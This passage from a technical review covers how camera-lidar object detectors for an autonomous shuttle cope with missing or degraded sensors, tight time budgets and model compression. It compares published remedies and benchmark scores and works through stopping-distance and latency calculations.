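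An mAP of 50.4 from cameras alone is high for this kind of test, but it is hard to say how much of it dropout explains. Narayanan and colleagues report no run without dropout, and their model has other features that should help. It combines eight successive frames, and it weighs the sensors separately in each cell of the grid:

$$Q=\frac{g\,Q_C/\sigma_C^2+(1-g)\,Q_L/\sigma_L^2}{g/\sigma_C^2+(1-g)/\sigma_L^2}$$

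Q_C and Q_L are the camera and lidar features for the cell, and σ_C² and σ_L² are the model's estimates of their uncertainty. The gate g, between 0 and 1, depends on evidence such as the number of laser points in the cell, the distance, and whether neighbouring cameras agree. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids the error in the 20-centimetre example. If the model detects that the lidar has become unreliable and reduces its weight to almost zero, the camera's share rises to almost one.

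The model may handle a partly failed sensor worse than a missing one. On nuScenes-C, a set of artificially corrupted nuScenes scenes, it scored 46.0 when part of the lidar's field of view was missing, compared with 50.4 with no lidar at all. The two tests may differ in other respects, but the gap would make sense if dropout in training removed only whole sensors, so that the model was never trained on partial lidar data.

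Sensor dropout during training protects a model only against the kinds of sensor loss included in that training. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) describes CMT, a 2023 model, as randomly masking camera inputs during training. In the paper's tests, CMT scored 70.1 mAP with both cameras and lidar, 60.0 without cameras, and 0.26 without lidar.

### Giving each sensor its own path in a shared format

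BEVFusion's merging step joins two lists of features, so a missing sensor leaves part of the result empty. Essl and colleagues changed this step in their model, SB-BEVFusion, which keeps a separate encoder for each sensor but makes both produce the same number of features per cell. The model averages the two sets of features when both sensors work, and passes one set through unchanged when only one does. Because the format stays the same, the same later layers can handle input from both sensors or from either one alone.

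They trained these shared layers on every scene three times, with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone, and averaged the three losses, ℓ_CL, ℓ_L and ℓ_C. The layers therefore train with a sensor missing much more often than they would at a dropout rate of 0.15. They also tried more elaborate ways of merging the features than simple averaging, including one that uses the lidar features to look up relevant information in the camera features. Simple averaging kept the largest share of its NDS across a range of corruptions, 76.8% compared with 74.9% for ordinary BEVFusion.

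UniBEV, a model from 2024, also gives each sensor its own path to a common grid and learns how much weight to give each sensor for each feature. The table shows the mAP of these models on the nuScenes validation set. The CMT scores come from Li and colleagues, who obtained the same UniBEV scores as Essl and colleagues, so the two tests appear to match.

| Model (mAP) | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
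|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.0 | 0.3 |

SB-BEVFusion retains 96% of its mAP on lidar alone, matching the lidar-only detector at 64.7. On cameras alone it retains 30%, well short of the camera-only detector at 35.6. UniBEV retains less on lidar alone (91%) but more on cameras alone (55%), where it almost matches the camera-only detector. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV does well because it uses a flexible search of the images to build its grid. Their own training method may also play a part. They froze the two encoders and trained only what comes after them, so SB-BEVFusion still relies on a camera encoder that was trained alongside lidar.

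SB-BEVFusion has nearly the same clean accuracy as BEVFusion. Its mAP is half a point higher and its NDS is 0.6 points lower, at 69.7 against 70.3. UniBEV loses 2.7 points of mAP and is slow. Dong and colleagues measured it at 417 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, compared with 71 for BEVFusion. At 8 metres per second, the shuttle would travel an extra 2.8 metres during the added delay, which is more than it would gain from many improvements in detection range.

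### Sending each object to the right expert

Choosing one sensor to rely on for the whole scene is often too coarse. A distant pedestrian may show up clearly in the image but return only two or three laser points, while a nearby van in the glare is clear in the lidar data but invisible in the image. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lets the model choose which sensor to rely on for each candidate object.

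Their model has three branches, one that reads camera features, one that reads lidar features and one that reads both. It starts from a set of object queries, which are candidate slots that each search for one object. For each query i, a small network called a router receives two pieces of evidence. One, e_i, summarises the camera and lidar features close to the query's position. The other, c, summarises the general conditions, such as rain or darkness. The router turns them into three probabilities and picks the branch with the highest:

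$$\pi_i=\text{softmax}\bigl(\text{MLP}([e_i;c])\bigr),\qquad \text{branch}_i=\arg\max_{m\in\{C,L,F\}}\pi_{i,m}$$

The MLP is a small neural network, softmax converts its outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and C, L and F stand for camera, lidar and fusion. During training, the software degrades or removes one sensor and gives the router the correct branch as a label. The model learns the summary of general conditions by matching it to a written description of the scene, but doesn't need the description once it is running.

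The router matters more than the branches. A single fusion branch scored 70.7 mAP. Three branches without a router scored 52.4, because nothing assigned objects to branches. Adding the router brought the score back to 70.8, and adding the summary of general conditions raised it to 71.1. The branches also have to be trained before the router. When Zhao and colleagues trained everything at once, the score was 65.7, probably because the router began assigning objects before the branches had learned anything useful.

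Accuracy on clean data therefore does not suffer, but Zhao and colleagues give no figures for added parameters or time, and no detection score for the complete loss of a sensor. A chart shows that the router sends most queries to the camera branch when the lidar fails and to the lidar branch when the cameras fail. This is the right behaviour, but the chart doesn't show how well the chosen branch then performs.

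A router can also send queries to the wrong decoder. MoME, a 2025 model, also routes queries to several expert decoders. Of the six models Dong and colleagues tested, it did best with black images and worst in severe low light. It seems to have handled dead cameras well but relied too much on dim ones, although the scores alone are not enough to show that the router was at fault. A router learns from the failures its developers simulate, so an engineer who adopts one needs to test it on failures that were not in its training.

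### Filling the gap from earlier frames

If a camera drops out for a fraction of a second, the previous images still contain most of what the next one would have shown. Li and colleagues built ModalPatch to take advantage of this. It can be added to an existing detector without changing the detector's parameters.

ModalPatch stores the features from the last six frames of each sensor. When a frame is missing, it estimates how the features have changed since the previous frame and adds that change to the most recent set. It also estimates how uncertain the result is in each part of the scene. It then uses each sensor's features to help correct the other's, giving less weight to the most uncertain parts. If the next frame is missing too, it stores the predicted features in place of real ones.

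The test removed camera and lidar frames at random and independently, so at a drop rate of 30%, exactly one sensor is missing in 42% of frames and both are missing in 9%.

| Model (mAP) | No loss | 30% of frames lost | With ModalPatch | 50% of frames lost | With ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |

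The gains are large for CMT and UniBEV but smaller for BEVFusion, whose NDS at the 50% rate rose only from 50.4 to 50.6. Clean accuracy stays the same because the detector uses its original features whenever they are available. BEVFusion slowed from 8.03 to 7.54 frames per second, which adds about 8 milliseconds per frame.

These results apply to brief interruptions. After six missing frames in a row, the memory contains only predictions based on other predictions. With random losses at a rate of 50%, that happens before only one frame in 64, so the test hardly covers it. A broken cable causes it within 0.8 seconds at 7.5 frames per second, during which the shuttle travels 6.4 metres. ModalPatch also can't compensate for a detector that never learned to use the remaining sensor. With cameras as the only input and half the frames lost, its prediction step raised CMT from 0.02 to 0.17 mAP.

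Predicted features can also miss new hazards. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb after both sensors fail, she is in none of the stored frames, so the model cannot predict her. The object list may still look complete, so the remedy itself can create plausible but wrong data. The system should warn the planner whenever the features are predictions and report their age.

### Repairing the features of a finished model

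Dong and colleagues designed the Post Fusion Stabilizer for developers who have already tested and approved a detector and may not want to retrain it. It corrects the merged features before they reach the detection step, while the rest of the model stays frozen.

The module corrects the features in three stages. It first adjusts their overall level and spread, which shift when all the images become darker. It then estimates how reliable each grid cell is, which it learns by comparing the number of laser points in intact and damaged scans. Finally, two small networks propose corrections, and a gate applies them mainly in the unreliable cells. At the start of training, the gate lets through only about 2% of the correction, so the detector behaves almost exactly as it did originally and changes only where that improves detection.

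With black images from all six cameras, the module raised BEVFusion's mAP from 62.6 to 63.8. In severe low light, mAP rose from 58.8 to 63.2, which is arguably the module's most useful result because dim images then did hardly more harm than black ones. With only every eighth lidar beam left, mAP rose from 12.1 to 17.5, still far too low for driving. Dong and colleagues did not test total loss of the lidar.

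The module has 3.3 million parameters, compared with BEVFusion's 40.8 million, and adds 5.7 milliseconds per frame. It raised mAP on clean data from 69.2 to 69.5. The comparison with other models somewhat favours the module, because it was trained on the same eight kinds of corruption used in the tests. A small trial on a real vehicle, with no further training, was a more independent test. On 200 frames from one camera and one lidar, the module raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night.

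### What the remedies cost, and which results can be compared

| Remedy | Clean mAP before and after | Added parameters | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality dropout (MambaFusion) | No run without dropout | None | None |
| Shared format (SB-BEVFusion) | 66.9 → 67.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Routing (SARFusion) | 70.7 → 71.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Feature completion (ModalPatch on BEVFusion) | 68.7, unchanged | Not reported | About 8 ms |
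| Repair module (Stabilizer on BEVFusion) | 69.2 → 69.5 | 3.3 million | 5.7 ms |

The measured overhead of each remedy is small, but the times come from desktop graphics cards, and a small onboard computer would be slower. Dropout and a shared format prepare a model for the lasting loss of a sensor, while feature completion covers short gaps. A repair module mostly helps when a sensor still works but delivers poor data. Developers can combine these remedies, as Li and colleagues did by attaching ModalPatch to UniBEV.

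Scores under sensor loss can be used to rank models only if they come from the same test or from tests that share a baseline. BEVFusion without cameras scored 56.4 in the tests by Essl and colleagues and 62.6 in those by Dong and colleagues, on the same dataset and for nominally the same failure. This 6.2-point gap is five times the gain from the Stabilizer with black images. Essl and colleagues had changed the size of the camera features and retrained the model, and the papers may also differ in what input they give the model when a camera is missing.

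Models with the same name can also differ. Yang and colleagues compare their model, CrossRay3D, with a different BEVFusion, which another group published in 2022. With all sensors working, the two versions of CrossRay3D score 70.0 and 71.0. Without cameras, CrossRay3D scores 66.5 and this BEVFusion scores 63.9. CrossRay3D is better in that test, but its 66.5 cannot be compared with SB-BEVFusion's 64.5.

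Weather corruption allows a fairer comparison. Three of the papers use nuScenes-C and list the same scores for ordinary BEVFusion.

| Model (mAP) | Clean | Fog | Snow | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 54.1 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| BEVFusion with Stabilizer | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| MambaFusion (2026) | 74.9 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

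All three remedies recover most of what BEVFusion loses in fog, and the differences between them are small. MambaFusion has the highest clean score but loses the most in fog, retaining 89% of that score while the other two retain at least 97% of theirs. Zhao and colleagues report that SARFusion scores 69.2 in fog, 7.8 points above CMT, the best competitor in their table, at 61.4. Dong and colleagues list CMT at 66.3 in fog and their repaired BEVFusion at 67.9, which reduces SARFusion's lead to 1.3 points.

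These results suggest that the shuttle should use a model with a shared format, trained on both sensors together and on each one alone. Training should also include severely dimmed and overexposed images, since most models handled black images better. Every design here is still weakest when it has only the camera.

### How an average hides the distant pedestrian

When a model retains 85% of its mAP, the loss is usually concentrated in particular objects, especially distant ones. Narayanan and colleagues compared BEVFusion with its lidar-only version at three ranges, with all sensors working normally.

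| Distance | Camera and lidar (mAP) | Lidar only (mAP) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 78.5 | 77.1 | 98% |
| 20–30 m | 64.6 | 60.4 | 93% |
| Beyond 30 m | 50.5 | 43.2 | 86% |

Laser beams get farther apart with distance, so a faraway pedestrian returns very few points and the camera contributes more to detecting her. The lidar-only version was trained to work without cameras, so a fused model that suddenly loses its cameras could do worse at long range. Li and colleagues show example scenes in which two such fused models miss many distant objects, but they give no scores by distance, and the other papers give none for a failed sensor.

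mAP further conceals such losses because it averages ten object classes, so a 30-point fall in average precision for pedestrians alone would lower it by only 3 points. It also combines results from all directions around the vehicle. When Yang and colleagues removed only the front camera, CrossRay3D still scored 68.5 mAP, even though the missing images all showed the area in front of the vehicle.

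The shuttle's night-time figures show how misleading this can be. Assume that it finds 95% of pedestrians at all relevant distances when both sensors work. With the camera alone at night, it finds 95% of those within 10 metres and 10% of those farther away. If 70% of the pedestrians in the test data are within 10 metres, its recall on the camera alone is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.695$$

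The shuttle's perception system misses nine out of ten pedestrians at 16.8 metres, the distance the shuttle needs to stop, even though it has retained 0.695/0.95 = 73% of its score, which many papers would describe as robust. Adding more close-up pedestrians to the test data would raise the retained score without making anyone safer. The figure that matters here is recall for pedestrians at and just beyond 16.8 metres, measured separately for each failed sensor and for day and night.

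### Robot policies with missing inputs

Robots that handle objects often use a learned policy, a model that turns sensor readings directly into movements. A robot arm's policy may use images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, joint angles, and touch-sensor readings. The scores above measure how accurately a model draws boxes around objects in recorded scenes, so they cannot predict how often such a robot would complete its task after losing an input.

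A robot's policy can also rely too heavily on joint angles. Suppose an arm at the shuttle's depot learned to plug in the charging cable from recordings of a person guiding it. If the recordings are smooth and similar, the current joint angles predict the next movement very well, so the policy may learn to replay a familiar motion and make little use of its cameras. The arm would then succeed with a failed camera as long as the shuttle parked in the usual place, but miss the socket if the shuttle stopped 10 centimetres further on. A test that removes the camera therefore also has to vary the socket's position, or a memorised motion will look like robustness. Masking the joint angles in some training examples, as modality dropout masks a sensor, would push the policy to use the images.

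Averages are misleading here too, because a task fails if any one step fails. Suppose the arm succeeds 99% of the time at finding the socket, 98% at gripping the plug, 99% at moving it into place and 95% at inserting it. It would then complete 91% of its attempts. If losing the touch sensor cuts the success rate for insertion to 50% and affects nothing else, the average over the four steps falls from 98% to 87%, but the arm completes only 48% of its attempts.

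Filling in missing data from earlier frames is also less promising for touch than for images. A street changes gradually between frames, but contact between plug and socket begins abruptly, and earlier touch readings contain little sign of it. A policy's mistakes also change what it sees next, whereas a detector's do not. If the arm pushes the plug askew while a sensor is missing, the policy may receive images unlike any in its training data, even after the sensor has come back.

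## Keeping perception reliable on limited computing power

Benchmarks set no time limit for processing each frame. The shuttle, however, keeps moving while its computer works, so an object list that arrives late is out of date. At its top speed of 8 metres per second, the shuttle travels 80 centimetres every tenth of a second.

The shuttle's 0.5-second delay comes from the software, which needs three frames of 100 milliseconds each to confirm a detection, and the brakes, which take 0.2 seconds to respond. If each frame takes 235 milliseconds instead, the delay grows to 0.9 seconds and the stopping distance grows from 16.8 to 20 metres, which has the same effect as losing 3.2 metres of detection range. A shuttle that detects a pedestrian at 18 metres would then hit them even with every sensor working, although it would have stopped in time with the shorter delay. *Autonomous Systems Dependability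 in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed responses, along with faults and wrong decisions, as possible causes of catastrophe.

### A time budget for one frame

Suppose the shuttle's computer has to finish a frame every 100 milliseconds. Its designers divide that time among the stages and record two figures for each.

| Stage | Average (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
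| Image capture and transfer | 10 | 15 |
| Waiting for the lidar rotation to finish | 15 | 50 |
| Camera and lidar encoders | 30 | 90 |
| Fusion and detection | 15 | 45 |
| Tracking and planning | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 235 |

On average the computer finishes each frame with 20 milliseconds to spare. But if one frame in 100 misses the deadline, 360 of the 36,000 frames processed each hour are late. A single late frame does little harm because the next one follows soon after, but three in a row would delay braking. If late frames occurred independently, the probability that any given three consecutive frames were all late would be 0.01³, or one in a million. That would happen about once in 28 hours of driving.

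Late frames are not independent, however. An overheated chip stays hot for minutes, so it can delay hundreds of frames in a row, and it slows several processing stages at once. Processing stages therefore have the same common-cause problem as sensors.

The worst-case running time is also hard to establish, because a later run may take longer than any that engineers have measured. For a simple processor, they can calculate an upper bound from the program itself. That is much harder on a chip whose parts compete for the same memory, so in practice they measure the running time under the heaviest load they can arrange and add a margin.

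### How heat, shared memory and waiting break the budget

An overheated chip slows down, which engineers call thermal throttling. Heavy workloads often cause it within minutes. Grover and colleagues cite a study in which mixed workloads cut sustained throughput by as much as 60% compared with a cold start. At that worst case, the shuttle's encoders, fusion and detection would take 45/0.4 = 112.5 milliseconds instead of 45, and the average frame would take almost 150. Heat from the graphics processor can also slow the main processor in the same package, which runs the sensor drivers and the planner. A speed test therefore has to continue until the temperature stops rising.

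Shared memory causes delays even when the chip is cool. Sensor data arrives in bursts, and the hardware often gives it priority, so the model has to wait for its own data. In studies that Grover and colleagues review, some robot policies ran at about 30 frames per second on their own but at only 6 to 12 with a realistic sensor load, which raised the time per frame from about 33 milliseconds to between 83 and 167.

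Ordinary operating systems add irregular delays. Linux divides processor time among all running programs, and on boards of this type it can delay a control program by 5 to 20 milliseconds. One such delay could use up all the shuttle's spare processing time. ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, also takes time to pack and copy messages between programs.

Fusion then has to wait for the slowest sensor. *MMEdge* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this wait in a system that recognises spoken words from sound and from video of the speaker's lips. On a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer module limited to two processor cores and 10 watts for the test, the sound was ready about 100 milliseconds before the video. A 90-millisecond delay in the first sample also delayed all the later ones.

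Such a backlog can grow without limit. If frames arrive every 100 milliseconds and each takes 110 milliseconds to process, the computer falls 10 milliseconds further behind with every frame. After a minute it is working on images that are 6 seconds old, and the shuttle has travelled 48 metres since they were taken. Software can prevent this by discarding every frame except the newest, which loses some data but keeps the rest current.

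Heavy electrical loads can also cause a true sensor fault. Huang and colleagues also fitted a drone with a camera, a radar and a Jetson Orin Nano. The radar shared its power supply with the motors, so after take-off the supply became unstable and the radar data became intermittent. A ground test with the motors off would not have revealed this fault.

### The memory limit

A model usually has too many parameters to fit in the chip's fast internal memory, so the computer reads them from main memory each time it runs the model. For N parameters of b bits each and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second, one pass through the model takes at least

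$$t \ge \frac{Nb}{8B}=\frac{7\times10^{9}\times 8}{8\times 200\times10^{9}}=0.035\ \text{seconds}$$

A model with 7 billion 8-bit parameters has to move about 7 gigabytes per pass, which takes 35 milliseconds at 200 gigabytes per second. Grover and colleagues put the bandwidth of chips for mobile machines at 25 to 204 gigabytes per second. At 25 gigabytes per second, the same pass would take 280 milliseconds.

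This limit matters most for large robot policies that, like language models, generate their output one number at a time. If a robot arm needs seven numbers for each command, the model must run seven passes, which take at least 245 milliseconds and allow about four commands a second. In one study, competing sensor traffic reduced the throughput of such policies by 15 to 30%, which would lengthen each pass from 35 milliseconds to between 41 and 50.

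The shuttle's detector, BEVFusion, is far smaller. Its 40.8 million parameters take up 82 megabytes at two bytes each, and reading them takes 0.4 milliseconds at the same bandwidth. It spends most of its time on arithmetic, on moving the much larger image features, and on lidar points, which the chip processes inefficiently. A faster processor would help this detector, but a large policy limited by memory bandwidth needs fewer parameters or fewer bytes per parameter.

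### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In a common 8-bit version, the software replaces each value x with a whole number q:

$$q=\text{round}\!\left(\frac{\text{clip}(x,-\alpha,\alpha)}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\alpha}{127},\qquad \hat{x}=s\,q$$

The threshold α is the largest value the format can represent, and "clip" cuts off anything beyond it. The step s is the distance between neighbouring values, and x̂ is the approximation the model uses. If α is 2.54, the step is 0.02.

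| Original value | Stored whole number | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.009 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 3.9 | 127 | 2.54 | 1.36 |

Developers know the parameters in advance and can choose a suitable threshold for them. Features depend on the input, so developers usually run sample images through the model and set the threshold from the values they observe. This step is called calibration, and the samples are normally clean. Glare might push features far beyond the threshold, as in the last row of the table. Fog might shrink them until they use only a few of the available steps. A missing lidar could change the merged features more than glare or fog would. These effects are a reason to suspect that quantisation harms a model most when its sensors are degraded or missing.

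Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute least. Setting scattered parameters to zero often saves no time, because many chips multiply by the zeros anyway, so developers prefer to remove whole blocks. If they measure each block's contribution only while the main sensor works, they may remove blocks the model needs when that sensor fails. For example, when BEVFusion has a working lidar, dirty camera lenses lower its mAP by only 4%. Pruning based on tests in that state would probably remove the camera blocks as almost useless, even though the vehicle would need them if the lidar failed.

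Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher. The training loss combines two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\ell\bigl(f_S(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,D\bigl(f_S(x),f_T(x)\bigr)$$

The first term measures how far the student's output f_S(x) is from the correct answer y, and the second measures how far it is from the teacher's output f_T(x). The weight λ sets the balance between them. Distillation can make a model much faster. Grover and colleagues describe OneDP, a robot policy that used distillation to replace many processing steps with one and went from about 1.5 to more than 60 updates a second. But the student learns only from the inputs it receives. If every training example includes lidar data, this loss doesn't train the student to match the teacher's output when lidar is missing. Developers who trained the teacher with modality dropout therefore need to use it again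 when training the student.

### Whether compression does more harm when the input is poor

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested quantisation on five sizes of YOLO12, a camera-only detector. Each model ran with 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit numbers on ordinary photographs and on versions with added blur, noise and other defects. Going from 32 bits to 16 barely reduced accuracy. The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows the share of mAP that each model lost in going from 32 bits to 8.

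| Model size | Clean images | Medium blur | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 18% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Small | 14% | 13% | 19% | 15% |
| Medium | 7% | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Large | 5% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Extra-large | 6% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

Quantisation reduced accuracy more on noisy images than on clean ones at every model size, although the difference was sometimes tiny. Blur had no consistent effect on the loss. The extra-large model lost 6% on clean images but 15% in medium noise, so the clean figure would understate the loss for a camera at night, when noise is strongest.

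Karimov and colleagues tried calibrating the models with an equal mix of clean and degraded images. This raised the extra-large model's mAP in medium noise from about 0.34 to 0.36, but lowered its mAP on clean images from 0.52 to 0.50. In low noise, its score did not change. Most of the smaller models' scores barely changed.

In a larger experiment, *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) found no general tendency in either direction. It tested 26 models that count people in camera images, using four datasets and 23 kinds of corruption at three strengths. For each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset, it measured how much the counting error rose from clean to corrupted images. Using eight-bit numbers made this rise smaller in 60 cases and larger in 44, a split that chance could easily produce. Sixteen-bit numbers again changed very little.

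Individual models still changed a great deal. On one dataset of street scenes, a small model called MCNN had an average error of 18.3 people on clean images with 32-bit numbers and 18.2 with 8-bit numbers. On corrupted images, quantisation raised its error by 25%, from 41.9 to 52.4. Tests on clean images alone would have missed this harm. Another model, FFNet-MobileNetV3, improved after quantisation on both clean and corrupted images in the same dataset. Engineers cannot predict from these results how quantisation will affect a particular detector, so the compressed version needs its own tests with poor input.

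Nor does an 8-bit model always run faster. Hasan and Peng measured speed and energy on a Jetson Orin NX in its 40-watt mode.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Speed of 8-bit version relative to 16-bit | Energy relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-EBC-RN50 | 135.5 | 2.26 | 0.44 |
| CSRNet | 16.3 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| ZIP-Pico | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| MCNN | 0.13 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

Hasan and Peng found that slow 8-bit models tended to need many extra steps to convert data between formats, but they did not prove that these steps caused the slowdown. Preparing the images on the main processor also took most of the total time, which limits how much time any change to the model can save. Karimov and colleagues say that 8-bit numbers reduce delay the most, but in their own measurements on a desktop graphics card, the 16-bit version was slightly faster at all five sizes. For a small detector,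 16 bits may be the better choice.

Energy per image ranged from 0.2 to 184 joules across the configurations that Hasan and Peng ran. The shuttle's six cameras, at ten frames a second, produce 60 images a second, so a 40-watt computer could use at most 0.67 joules per image, which would leave none for the lidar. A weakness of the study is that the accuracy figures come from a data-centre processor, while the speed and energy figures come from the Jetson.

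### Compression with a missing sensor

A limited literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that quantised a camera–lidar detector and then removed a sensor. The closest direct test is in *Modality-Aware Zero-Shot Pruning and Sparse Attention for Efficient Multimodal Edge Inference* (2026), which compares pruning methods on time-series data from several kinds of sensor. A method that ignores which sensor each part of the model serves did worse than one that takes this into account, even with all the data present, and its results deteriorated further when 40% of the modalities were missing. This supports the worry about deleting the backup, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a vehicle.

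Developers can measure how compression affects their own model by testing each sensor combination before and after, but they also need to weigh lost accuracy against saved time. If compression saves the shuttle 20 milliseconds per frame, it saves 60 milliseconds over the three frames needed to confirm a pedestrian, which shortens the stopping distance by 0.48 metres at 8 metres per second. If compression also shortens the detection range by 30 centimetres with both sensors and by 2 metres with the lidar alone, the shuttle gains 18 centimetres of margin in normal operation and loses about 1.5 metres when the cameras fail. It would still stop in time, since its margin on lidar alone is 13.2 metres, but a faster vehicle with a smaller margin might not.

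That calculation holds only if the original model meets its deadline. If it doesn't, compression may prevent a growing backlog and save far more than half a metre.

### Adapting the work to the conditions

A smaller model saves the same amount of computation on every frame. Other designs vary the amount of computation. MMEdge does this by processing each piece of data as soon as it arrives, switching between larger and smaller models, and stopping early when more data seems unnecessary.

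For one sensor m, Huang and colleagues calculate the time L_m from the start of data collection as

$$L_m=\max(E_m,S)\times N+A_m,\qquad L=\max_m L_m+F$$

Here N is the number of pieces, S the interval at which they arrive, and E_m the time needed to encode one. A_m is the time needed to combine the pieces, and F the time for fusion and the final prediction. Suppose a second of video arrives as 30 frames, 33 milliseconds apart. If encoding a frame takes 25 milliseconds, the computer finishes each frame before the next one arrives, so little work remains after the last frame. If heat raises the encoding time to 40 milliseconds, the 30 frames take 1,200 milliseconds to encode, and encoding finishes 200 milliseconds late. A pipelined design can thus slow somewhat without any effect, then fall behind quickly once encoding a frame takes longer than the interval between frames.

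An encoder that processes frames separately cannot detect movement between them. In an early trial, separate processing cut the delay by about 80 milliseconds but reduced accuracy by about 20%. Huang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by exchanging some features between neighbouring frames and adding the differences between them.

MMEdge chooses a model size and a frame rate using a table of delays measured beforehand and a small predictor of accuracy. It reached 76.4% accuracy with a limit of 120 milliseconds and 91.9% with a limit of 160 milliseconds. For the early exit, another small classifier estimates whether the remaining video would change the answer once the sound and part of the video are ready. MMEdge stops if the estimated probability of a correct early answer exceeds 50%.

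*FUSIONSENSE* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model beside each sensor decides whether to send a frame to a large fusion model on a server. To train the small models, the team ran the large one with both colour images and depth data, then ran it again with each blanked in turn. If the answer stayed the same without the colour image, they labelled that image as safe to drop. They also built a compact fusion model for a computer on the machine itself, but its savings were only about 1%.

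Wearable devices can also collect less data. *Sense Less, Infer More* (2026) describes a controller that sets when each body-worn sensor takes readings.

| Design | Hardware or data | Delay, energy or sensing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMEdge, lip reading | Jetson Xavier NX | 138 ms, or 192 ms without early exits | Within 3% of the best alternative |
| MMEdge, people tracked from a drone | Jetson Orin Nano | Delay down by 76% or "over 80%" (the paper gives both) | 70.5% overlap with the true position |
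| FusionSense | Small Edge TPU chip beside the sensor, desktop-class server | 33 times less energy if 1% of frames matter, 11 times less if 10% do | 92% less quality loss than a single-sensor filter, at 30% less data |
| Adaptive wearable sensing | Recordings from body-worn sensors | 38% of full sensing, or 79% without the controller | 99.1%, or 98.9% without the controller |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The energy figures for FusionSense are also partly estimates, because Yun and colleagues measured how long the small chip ran but took its power consumption from earlier studies. FusionSense's savings depend on most frames being uninteresting. A straight line through the two results suggests that the filters always use about 2.4% of the original energy, and that each frame that matters uses a further 67% of the energy it used before.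 On that estimate, if 60% of the shuttle's frames contained a person or a vehicle, energy use would fall only by a factor of about 2.3. Sending the frames that pass the filters to a server would also be too slow and too uncertain for emergency braking.

Early exits have a different weakness, because they shorten the average processing time more than the worst-case time. MMEdge stopped early more often on easy recordings than on hard ones. A confusing street scene would therefore take longest to process when the shuttle has the least time, and the system must still allow time for a full run. The 50% threshold is reasonable for recognising words, where a mistake does little harm, but a shuttle should not ignore its remaining camera data at that threshold.

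### Saving power without losing the spare sensor

Most power-saving designs look for data that the system can do without. When all sensors work, that data comes from redundant sensors. In FusionSense's training labels, for example, if the colour image and the depth data would each be enough on their own, the rule keeps the depth data and drops the image. The design therefore discards one sensor's data when the two sensors could have checked each other.

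Tests of systems that turn off sensing adaptively can miss the risk that one of the remaining sensors fails. *Sense Less, Infer More* tests random sensor loss, but with the adaptive controller disabled, so the test measures how well the model handles missing data when everything else is available. It doesn't cover a sensor failure after the controller has already turned off most of the sensing.

Suppose the shuttle switches its lidar off on clear days and needs 5 seconds to restart it. When the shuttle turns into low sun, its camera's range drops to about 10 metres, and it travels 40 metres before the lidar is ready. A switched-off sensor can replace a failed one only if it restarts faster than the danger develops. It can also break without anyone noticing, and the earlier calculation showed that an unnoticed first failure made a double failure ten times more likely.

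Heat makes the conflict worse. Grover and colleagues note that a system near its thermal limit may have to slow or disable some of its sensing. Strong sun warms the computer's case and can also blind the camera. If the software responded to the heat by switching off the lidar, the system could lose both sensors at once.

The benefit of saving power depends on the machine. On a drone, an extra 10 to 15 watts of computing can shorten the flight by several minutes, according to research that Grover and colleagues cite. If the shuttle's lidar draws 20 watts, it uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours in a ten-hour shift, or 0.5% of a 40-kilowatt-hour battery, so switching it off to save power would make little sense.

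The shuttle can instead keep the lidar on and reduce the computing load by processing every fourth rotation rather than every second one. New lidar data then arrives every 200 milliseconds. Three such frames and the brakes' response take 0.8 seconds, which gives a stopping distance of 19.2 metres. The lidar alone detects pedestrians at 30 metres, so it remains a useful spare with half the processing, and a lidar fault would still show up quickly.

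### Errors in memory

Radiation, heat or a weak memory cell can flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or back, and Ranjbar and colleagues warn that physical faults become more frequent as chip components shrink. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the earlier example, 37 represented 0.74. Flipping its lowest bit gives 36, or 0.72, which hardly matters, but flipping its highest bit gives −91, or −1.82.

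A flipped bit can do far more damage in a 32-bit number, because some of the bits set the scale. One flip can turn 0.74 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which may spoil every later calculation that uses it. Quantisation limits such errors, since an 8-bit number can't leave its fixed range. An error in a feature disappears with the next frame, but an error in a stored parameter affects every frame until the computer reloads the model.

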